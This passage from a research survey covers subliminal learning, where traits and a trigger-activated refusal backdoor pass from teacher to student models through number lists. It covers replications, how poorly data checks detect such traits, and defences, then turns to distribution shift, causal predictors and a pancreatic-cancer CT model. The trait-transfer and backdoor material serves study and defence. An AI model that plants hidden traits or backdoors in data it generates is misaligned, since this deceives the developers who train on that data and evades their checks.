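Hadley and Gultepe's other main result conflicts with the steering-vector account. When they created a teacher by adding a steering vector, its student learned to imitate that vector, but when they used a system prompt instead, the student learned the preference without showing a similar vector. The two teams calculated the vector differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Blank and colleagues used the instruction to love the animal, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests such as "Tell me about cats". But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to learn a steering vector directly from the prompted teacher's lists, which is harder to reconcile with the steering-vector account.

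Models may also differ in whether they carry the trait mainly in how often they use each number or in how they arrange the numbers. Tang and colleagues counted how often a Pythia teacher used each number at the start of its answers, then replaced every number in an ordinary model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. This destroyed any pattern in the order of the numbers, but the new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo, another open model, lists made this way passed on only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling numbers between lists greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano.

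### Replications and exceptions

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, an independent team (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) tested open models and found the basic effect in Qwen, a weaker effect in Gemma, and hardly any in Ministral. They couldn't repeat the main GPT-4.1 experiments because OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for that model.

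Students picked up their teachers' preferences for politicians more strongly than those for animals. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. But students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less well than numbers. One-digit numbers carried more of the signal than three-digit ones, although the team had expected them to carry less because they leave the teacher fewer choices.

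Even the same model can give different results. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students, which were based on the 8-billion-parameter version, chose the teacher's animal almost every time.

Tang and colleagues tested the strongest form of the original claim, that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. They trained many students with different settings and counted how often a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than about 6% of runs.

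| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different start and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

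Transfer therefore does not require a shared start, although it is usually much weaker without one. This contradicts the original claim about language models but not the theorem. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

The effect crossed between models more easily when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, with a preference for bears passing on in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that traits, including positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin, also transferred between model families through ordinary-looking text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) attributes such transfer to the broad range of questions the teacher answers. Ordinary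 text can also carry faint but meaningful associations that any model could learn, so these results are weaker evidence about the number lists.

Other experiments have found limits on which traits can pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers taught a teacher model a numerical task and had it write 250,000 lists of words, with no digits and no words from the task. A student trained on these lists and some general answers learned the task if it was trained on the teacher's probabilities, but not if it was trained only on the text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found a similar limit for a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Teachers that refused to answer whenever a trigger appeared passed on little of this behaviour through text. Broader behaviour, such as how a model answers a benchmark, did pass through number lists.

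### Unreadable instructions that carry meaning

Some text looks like nonsense to people but has a usable meaning for language models. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for such strings that could replace ordinary sentences. They then replaced each instruction in LIMA, a small, high-quality set of instructions and answers, with an unreadable equivalent.

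They fine-tuned three models on this version and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on the original. In a benchmark that judges which of two answers is better, with an adjustment for length, a score of 50% would mean that the two did equally well:

| Model | Share of comparisons won after training on unreadable instructions |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 49.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 52.2% |

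The models may have learned much of their skill from the answers in the training set, which stayed readable. But they could also answer ordinary questions about unreadable text, which is better evidence that they understood it. Duan and colleagues found that the models ignored irrelevant tokens and inferred the meaning from the rest.

The strings also worked on different models and tasks. They carry the content of an instruction, whereas a number list from an owl-loving teacher has no message about owls that another model can read. Deleting all the unreadable text from a training set could therefore remove useful examples as well as harmful ones.

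### Checking the training data

Reading the number lists is a poor way to check them for traits, and simple statistics may not help either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a basic classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher model's lists from ordinary ones. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A stronger classifier might do better, and counting how often each number appears should reveal more in models like Pythia, where these frequencies carry much of the signal.

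*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested a method for tracing which tokens in the training data cause the trait. For most animals, it mostly identified divergence tokens. But the tokens it ranked as least influential sometimes passed on as much of the trait as a random selection did, so keeping only those tokens would not reliably filter out the trait.

The evidence conflicts on whether rewriting the text removes the signal. Hadley and Gultepe cite Schrodi and colleagues' finding that paraphrasing destroys it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Gisler and colleagues in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing and passed even through text that contradicted them.

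Developers can check the student model instead of the data. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes a training method that limits how far the student's internal activity can move in a direction linked to the trait. The method greatly reduced transfer of the trait without making the student worse at its intended task, but developers must know which trait to watch for.

In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) try to find and suppress hidden traits that nobody has named in advance. They compare the parameter changes from training on several data sets generated by the same teacher model. The data sets teach different skills, but the hidden trait should appear in all of them. The method identified animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. Developers would need varied data from one teacher,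 and might also have to distinguish an unwanted trait from a harmless habit that appears in every data set.

Companies train models on text from other models, so a trait could spread this way by accident. In these experiments, though, researchers deliberately gave the teacher a trait, usually a simple preference, and trained the student on little besides that teacher's output. They did not test a commercial training run, where one teacher's text may be only a small part of the data.

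## What decides whether a learned signal survives a change of data

In each of the eight cases so far, a signal that worked in one setting was then applied in another. The table gives one result from each case.

| Signal | Could people read it? | What tied it to the label | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint patterns in photographs | No | Regularities in the photographs | An attacker altered the pixels slightly | Accuracy fell from 95% to 0% |
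| Source of a COVID-19 X-ray | Side markers yes, contrast no | Positives and negatives came from different places | X-rays came from Spain | Half of the performance disappeared |
| Race in chest X-rays | No | Unknown, but partly how staff took the X-rays | X-rays came from other hospitals | AUC stayed at 0.96 or above |
| Risk of sudden death in ECGs | Only a small part, after researchers found it | Probably a disease of the heart muscle | Patients came from other countries, with other definitions of the outcome | AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.82 and 0.77 |
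| Doctors' orders in sepsis records | Yes | Doctors already suspected sepsis | Only scores from before the first order counted | AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 |
| Resemblance to known drug complexes | Yes, with a similarity search | Chemists study many variants of one molecule | Near-duplicates left the training data | One model's typical error grew from 11-fold to 30-fold |
| Safety of a group of stones in Go | Yes | The rules of Go, in positions that self-play reached | An opponent built rings | KataGo lost 97% of games |
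| A teacher's favourite animal in number lists | No | Teacher and student started as the same model | The student started as a different model | The preference usually passed on much more weakly |

Whether people can read a signal does not predict its outcome in the last column. Models that relied on antibiotic orders or rings of stones failed, even though people can easily recognise both. Networks went on recognising patients' race in chest X-rays from other hospitals, although nobody can point to it in the images. Unreadable signals can also fail, as contrast and sharpness probably did in the COVID-19 detectors.

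The source of the correlation is a better guide. Signals that depended on how people had collected the data, on what doctors had already done or on a shared starting model lost most of their value when those conditions no longer held. The ECG signal probably comes from the patient's own heart, and most of it survived a change of country. Photographs and Go fit this pattern less well. Their signals came from a reliable source, but an opponent searched for inputs on which the model's rule fails.

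Researchers often identified a signal's source only after the signal had failed, which weakens this comparison. They are still unsure of the source in the race and ECG cases. The eight cases were also ones that attracted attention, so they are not a fair sample of machine learning.

### The stability condition

Let s be a signal and y the label. The signal keeps its full value in a new setting if

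P_new(y | s) = P_old(y | s)

The condition is that cases with a given value of the signal are as likely to have the label after the change as before, though the values themselves may become more or less common. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, apply this condition to a set of features taken together. They assume that some subset of the features has the same relation to the label in every setting, while the rest may change.

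For a sign that a disease produces, it is often too strict to require that the same share of people with the sign have the disease in every population. Suppose a sign occurs in 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, 89% of people with the sign have the disease. In a population where 1% are sick, only 7.5% of people with the sign have it, although P(s | y), how often the sign appears in sick and in healthy people, is the same. A model that uses such a sign will still rank patients equally well, but developers have to adjust its probabilities and probably its threshold.

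A signal can also weaken but remain useful. Suppose two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and two signals each equal y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A model that uses only the first signal is right 84.1% of the time. The best model for the training data adds the two signals and is right 92.1% of the time.

Now let the second signal equal k · y plus the same noise in the new setting, so k is the share of its strength that remains. The accuracy of the model that adds them is

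Φ((1 + k) / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The model matches the first signal alone when (1 + k)/√2 = 1, which gives k = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The second signal therefore helps as long as it keeps at least 41% of its strength.

| Second signal in the new setting | First signal only | Both, with equal weight | Both, with half weight on the second |
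|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84.1% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Keeps 41% of its strength | 84.1% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Vanishes | 84.1% | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Reverses | 84.1% | 50.0% | 67.3% |

A developer who distrusts the second signal can halve its weight. Compared with full weight, this lowers accuracy by about one percentage point if nothing changes and raises it by 17 points if the signal reverses. The 41% threshold applies only to signals of equal strength. If the second signal were twice as strong as the first, it would need to keep just 31% of its strength to be worth using, but the model would be right only 9% of the time if that signal reversed.

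### Should a model use only causes?

Many researchers expect signals that are causes to stay predictive when the data changes. If smoking causes a disease in one city, it should also cause it in the next, but something that only accompanies the disease in the first city may not accompany it in the second. A developer could therefore train a model only on features that cause the label.

There is a theorem behind this advice, which Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state roughly as follows:

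θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[L(y, f_θ(x))]

f_θ is a model with parameters θ, L is its loss on one case, and Q is any distribution that can result from setting the features to new values without changing how the causes produce y. "Sup" means the worst case over these distributions. The causal model therefore has the smallest worst-case error. In the example with two signals, an opponent choosing k would make the second signal point strongly to the wrong class, so the safest model ignores that signal. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a similar result for their stable subset.

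The theorem needs data that include every cause of y. It also concerns the worst case, and the next hospital may be nothing like that case. Nastl and Hardt tested whether the advice works on ordinary data. They used 16 tasks, such as predicting diabetes, income, voting or death in hospital from tables of facts about people. Each table came with several *domains*, such as different groups of people, so they could train a model on some and test it on another.

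For each task, the researchers sorted the features using published research and expert advice. The diabetes data have 25 features. Four are almost certainly causes: sex, education, past smoking and marital status. A wider set of 17 adds possible causes such as obesity, diet and exercise, which diabetes can also change. Six others are effects, including high blood pressure and heart disease. The researchers trained about 42,000 models of many kinds on the different sets.

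Models that used all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new domains. In all 16, the wider set of causes also did better than the narrow one. The causal models generally did not lose less accuracy on new domains, and in seven tasks the models with all the features lost significantly less. The narrow set lost less only for death in hospital, where its model predicted the more common outcome for everyone and so had no signal to lose.

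Five tasks included features that were effects of the label, and adding even these to the causes improved accuracy on the new domain in all five. In two of those tasks, however, a model given only the effects did extremely badly on the new domain. Training methods designed to find stable or causal relations did no better than ordinary models given the wider set of causes.

Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, in case they had sorted a few features wrongly. The only subsets that clearly beat the full set were for predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. All of them left out the skill that the question tests, which is almost certainly a cause of the pupil's result.

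They suggest that using all the available information might work because, if two places differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best predictor in one is also the best in the other. They add that causal effects also vary from place to place. Smaller classes, for example, seem to have helped pupils in Tennessee much more than in California.

### Objections to the test

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) looked again at the three tasks where the causal models lagged furthest behind: income, public health insurance and voting. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had listed as causes were among those whose relation to the label changed most between domains. For income, these included race and place of birth. The relation hardly changed for many features that were not on the list.

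A true causal mechanism should stay the same, so Machlanski and colleagues infer that the list contains mistakes or that unmeasured confounders distort the relations. *When Shift Happens* (2025) also attributes failures under changed data to confounding. On this view, the 16 tasks did not test the theorem, because its conditions did not hold.

Nastl and Hardt agree that their results do not disprove the theorem, but they doubt that its conditions are realistic. The objection gives that doubt some support, because a developer who wants to use only causes has to rely on the same kind of list, drawn up from research and expert opinion before anyone has seen the new data. If careful researchers produce a list full of unstable features, others probably will too.

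Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case where the causal model wins. They generated data from

y = a·x + s·(b · r) + noise

where x is the cause, r is a list of other features, and a and b are fixed. In training, s was 1. A model with all the features did better when s stayed at 1 in the test, and a model with x alone did better when s was −1.

If all the features and the noise are independent with a variance of 1, the average squared error is 1 + (1 − s)²‖b‖² with all the features and 1 + s²‖b‖² with x alone. Using all the features is better whenever s is above ½, so the other features can lose almost half their effect and including them will still give a lower error.

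The simulation is better evidence about stability than about causes. Both x and r enter the formula for y in the same way, and x does better only because its coefficient stays fixed. Machlanski and colleagues note that features which are not causes can also be stable, and give the example of predicting an illness from its symptoms. An ECG trace does not cause sudden death, so a rule that allowed only causes would have rejected the sudden-death network.

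### How severe the shifts in benchmarks are

The remaining objection is that Nastl and Hardt's domains were too alike. They ran simulations and found that a shift has to be strong before causal features give the best accuracy on new data. If standard tests contain only mild shifts, models that use all the features will have an advantage.

Work on image collections suggests that this often happens. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that the DomainBed study compared 14 training methods on seven image collections and traced most of the reported gains to inconsistent testing. It also cites the paper that introduced NICO++, a later benchmark, which measured the shifts in earlier collections and found that they covered only a narrow range. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated. The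 original training data of large models may also include some of the test pictures, which would make the tests even easier.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of benchmark. In the first, a simple cue such as colour or background changes sharply between training and test, and methods that target the cue tend to work. In the second, many subtle things change at once, and the conditions these methods need may not hold.

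The amount of training data also matters. The paper's experiment with coloured digits compares a model trained in the ordinary way with one that saw the digits in grey and so could not use colour. Both were tested on data where the role of colour had changed. With 500 training pictures, the ordinary model scored 69.0% and the grey model 82.0%. With 2,000 pictures, they scored 90.0% and 93.0%. A researcher using the same kind of data could therefore find a serious problem or a minor one, depending on how much data there was.

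*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes a harder test, a set of questions about pictures in which a misleading cue competes with the right one. It tested vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, and the best answered only 37.9% of the questions correctly. But a collection of misleading cases does not measure how often such cases occur in ordinary use.

Nastl and Hardt's finding is good evidence about tables of facts where the groups differ moderately, which is common. But it would be a mistake to apply it to a shift as severe as the one between the COVID-19 collections. Nastl and Hardt say causal methods may do better at predicting who would die of pneumonia outside hospital and at predicting deaths after a hospital changes its record system. In both cases, the habits that shaped the training records would be missing or different.

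### Using an unstable signal safely

A developer can keep an unstable signal if they relearn what it indicates when the data changes. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood and colleagues, 2023) proposes using a model's stable features to learn what its unstable ones indicate in the new setting, without new labels.

The two signals above can show how this works. Suppose the second signal has reversed at a new hospital, but nobody there knows the correct labels. The developer can use the sign of the first signal as a provisional label ŷ, which is right 84.1% of the time. If the two signals' errors are independent within each class, the average of ŷ times the second signal is

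k · (0.841 − 0.159) = 0.68k

The developer measures this average on the hospital's unlabelled cases, gets −0.68, and concludes that k is −1. Flipping the second signal brings accuracy back to 92.1%. If the average had been zero, the developer would have dropped the signal, and accuracy would have been 84.1%.

The method fails if the errors in the two signals are correlated. Suppose the first signal is the density of the lungs in an X-ray, the second is the image's overall contrast, and one machine setting affects both. The provisional labels will then correlate with contrast even when contrast has nothing to do with disease, and the developer will keep a useless signal. The developer also has to know that the first signal is stable.

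Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when every label occurs equally often with every value of that feature. They prove their results for linear models with more parameters than training examples, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

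A small made-up example shows the mechanism. The true rule is y = 2a + 2b. A third feature, s = a + b, adds no information beyond a and b. The only training example has a = 1, b = 0, s = 1 and y = 2.

- Without s, training gives a a weight of 2 and b a weight of 0. The model predicts 2a, so it is off by 2 when b is 1.
- With s, the smallest weights that fit are 1 on a and 1 on s. The model predicts a + s = 2a + b, so it is off by only 1 when b is 1.

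The redundant feature s let the model capture part of b's effect, even though b never varied in the training data. If s had been a − b instead, the model would have predicted 2a − b and been off by 3, so removing s would have helped. People for whom b is 0 get the same prediction in every version, so removing s can affect one group and not another. Khani and Liang found similar effects in nonlinear models that detect toxic comments or classify photographs of faces.

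They also describe a remedy called robust self-training, in which a model that uses all the features helps train one that does not rely on the spurious feature. This method removed the feature's influence without lowering overall accuracy.

### An unsettled case: pancreatic cancer before it is visible

In April 2026, Mukherjee, Antony and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published a model called REDMOD in the journal *Gut*. It looks for pancreatic cancer in CT scans that radiologists had read as normal. It outlines the pancreas, then takes what Mayo Clinic describes as hundreds of measurements of the tissue's texture and structure. Doctors usually find this cancer too late to cure it, so a real early signal would be valuable.

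According to BMJ Group, which publishes *Gut*, the researchers collected scans from 219 patients taken between three months and about three years before their diagnosis. They compared these with scans from 1,243 people who did not develop the disease in the following three years. On a separate test set, REDMOD had an AUC of 0.82. It flagged 73.0% of future cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 81.1% of the other people (its specificity). The median scan came 475 days before diagnosis.

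Flora's *REDMOD Flagged Pancreatic Cancer an Average of 16 Months Before Diagnosis* gives the counts behind these figures. The model flagged 46 of 63 patients who later had cancer and 81 of 430 who did not. These counts give a sensitivity of 73.0% and a specificity of 81.2%, which match the published figures apart from rounding. With only 63 cancer patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 61% and 82%.

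Reports describe REDMOD as nearly twice as sensitive as two radiologists who found 38.9% of the cancers in the same scans, but it also raised more false alarms. The radiologists' specificity averaged 92.2%, according to Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier*. A fairer comparison would raise REDMOD's threshold until its specificity matched theirs. If its scores for scans with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width, its sensitivity would then be somewhere around 45% to 53%, which is still better than the radiologists' but not twice as high.

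One in eight people in the test set went on to develop cancer, far more than in any group that doctors would scan. If 1 in 100 people scanned will develop it, then among 10,000 people:

- 100 will develop the cancer, and REDMOD flags 73 of them;
- 9,900 will not, and it flags about 1,870 of them.

About 4% of the alarms are right (73 of roughly 1,940). The figure for the radiologists would be about 5%. About 14% of REDMOD's alarms would be right in a group where 4 in 100 people will develop the cancer. An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth raising if the next test is cheap and safe, as with mammograms. GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reports that nobody has yet defined what doctors should do after a REDMOD alarm.

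### What REDMOD may be detecting

*Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection*, a review of the field, reports an AUC of 0.98 for an earlier model by Mukherjee and colleagues. That model used scans from 155 people who were later diagnosed and 265 controls. The newer, lower figure of 0.82 is easier to believe, but it does not prove that the earlier score was inflated, because the two sets of data differ.

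REDMOD was also tested externally, on 539 people from several hospitals and 80 from a public collection. It correctly cleared 81.3% of the first group and 87.5% of the second. These figures are reassuring about false alarms, but they don't measure whether REDMOD can find cancers elsewhere, because a model that never raised an alarm would have scored 100% on both tests.

The researchers matched the two groups by age, sex and scan date, but the future patients were still 69 years old on average and the others 64. The pancreas changes with age, so REDMOD may partly be detecting age. If ages within each group have a standard deviation of ten years, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.64, which could explain some of REDMOD's 0.82 but not most of it.

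Diabetes is a more serious possibility. Pancreatic cancer can cause diabetes long before anyone finds a tumour, and diabetes may be associated with changes in the pancreas. If diabetes was more common among the future cancer patients, REDMOD could have learned to recognise signs of it. That signal would be genuine and might well hold at other hospitals. But the researchers want to use REDMOD mainly on people who have just developed diabetes. Since everyone in that group has diabetes, a sign of it can't help identify which of them will be diagnosed with cancer, and k in the two-signal example would be close to zero.

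The timing of the signal does not settle whether REDMOD detects early tumours or a lasting trait that raises the risk of cancer, such as long-standing damage to the pancreas. A growing cancer should be harder to detect in earlier scans. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* gives a sensitivity of 75% both for scans taken 3 to 12 months before diagnosis and for those taken 12 to 24 months before, and 68% for older ones. The groups at each interval were small, so a real decline could have gone unnoticed. REDMOD also gave the same answer for 90% to 92% of scans when it examined another scan of the same patient taken some months apart. The researchers take this stability as a sign of reliability, but one would also expect it if the model had found a lasting trait. Such a trait would be worth knowing about, but a surgeon who looked for a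 tumour would not find one.

The other cases suggest checks that researchers could run on the scans they already have:

1. Calculate the AUC separately within each hospital and type of scanner. A difference in where the two groups had their scans could pass for a sign of disease.
2. Take the same measurements from another organ, such as the spleen. This is a form of input-removal test. If the spleen predicts pancreatic cancer nearly as well, the signal comes from the scanner or from general health.
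3. Run REDMOD on people who later developed a different serious illness, as Obermeyer's team did with non-arrhythmic deaths. It should not flag them much more often than healthy people.
4. Compare future cancer patients who had new diabetes only with other people who had new diabetes.

The fourth check matters most for the planned use, and Mayo's prospective study, AI-PACED, is directly relevant to it. The National Cancer Institute lists the study as open to people whose blood sugar shows new diabetes and who score high on ENDPAC, a standard risk scale. Participants choose one of three groups. Those in the first have a CT scan and give blood at the start, after six months and after twelve months. Those in the second only give blood, and those in the third only let researchers follow their medical records. The researchers will follow all three groups for up to three years.

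Everyone in the study has new diabetes, so recognising diabetes cannot help REDMOD tell patients apart. The scans follow a fixed schedule, so the reason for a scan cannot help either. The study should show how often REDMOD raises false alarms in the people it is meant for, what further tests those alarms lead to, and whether patients will keep coming back for scans.

Clinical Trials Finder's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer* lists a planned enrolment of 100, which is too small to measure how many cancers REDMOD finds. If 4% of participants develop the disease, there would be four cancers across three groups, with perhaps one or two among the people who have scans. Even if all 100 chose the scans, the false-alarm rate would also be uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

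The researchers also plan to compare how many cancers doctors catch early in the scanned and unscanned groups. But the numbers are small, and people who volunteer for three CT scans may differ from those who decline, for instance in how soon they see a doctor about a symptom. A far larger trial that assigned scans at random would be needed to learn whether the alarms help people live longer.
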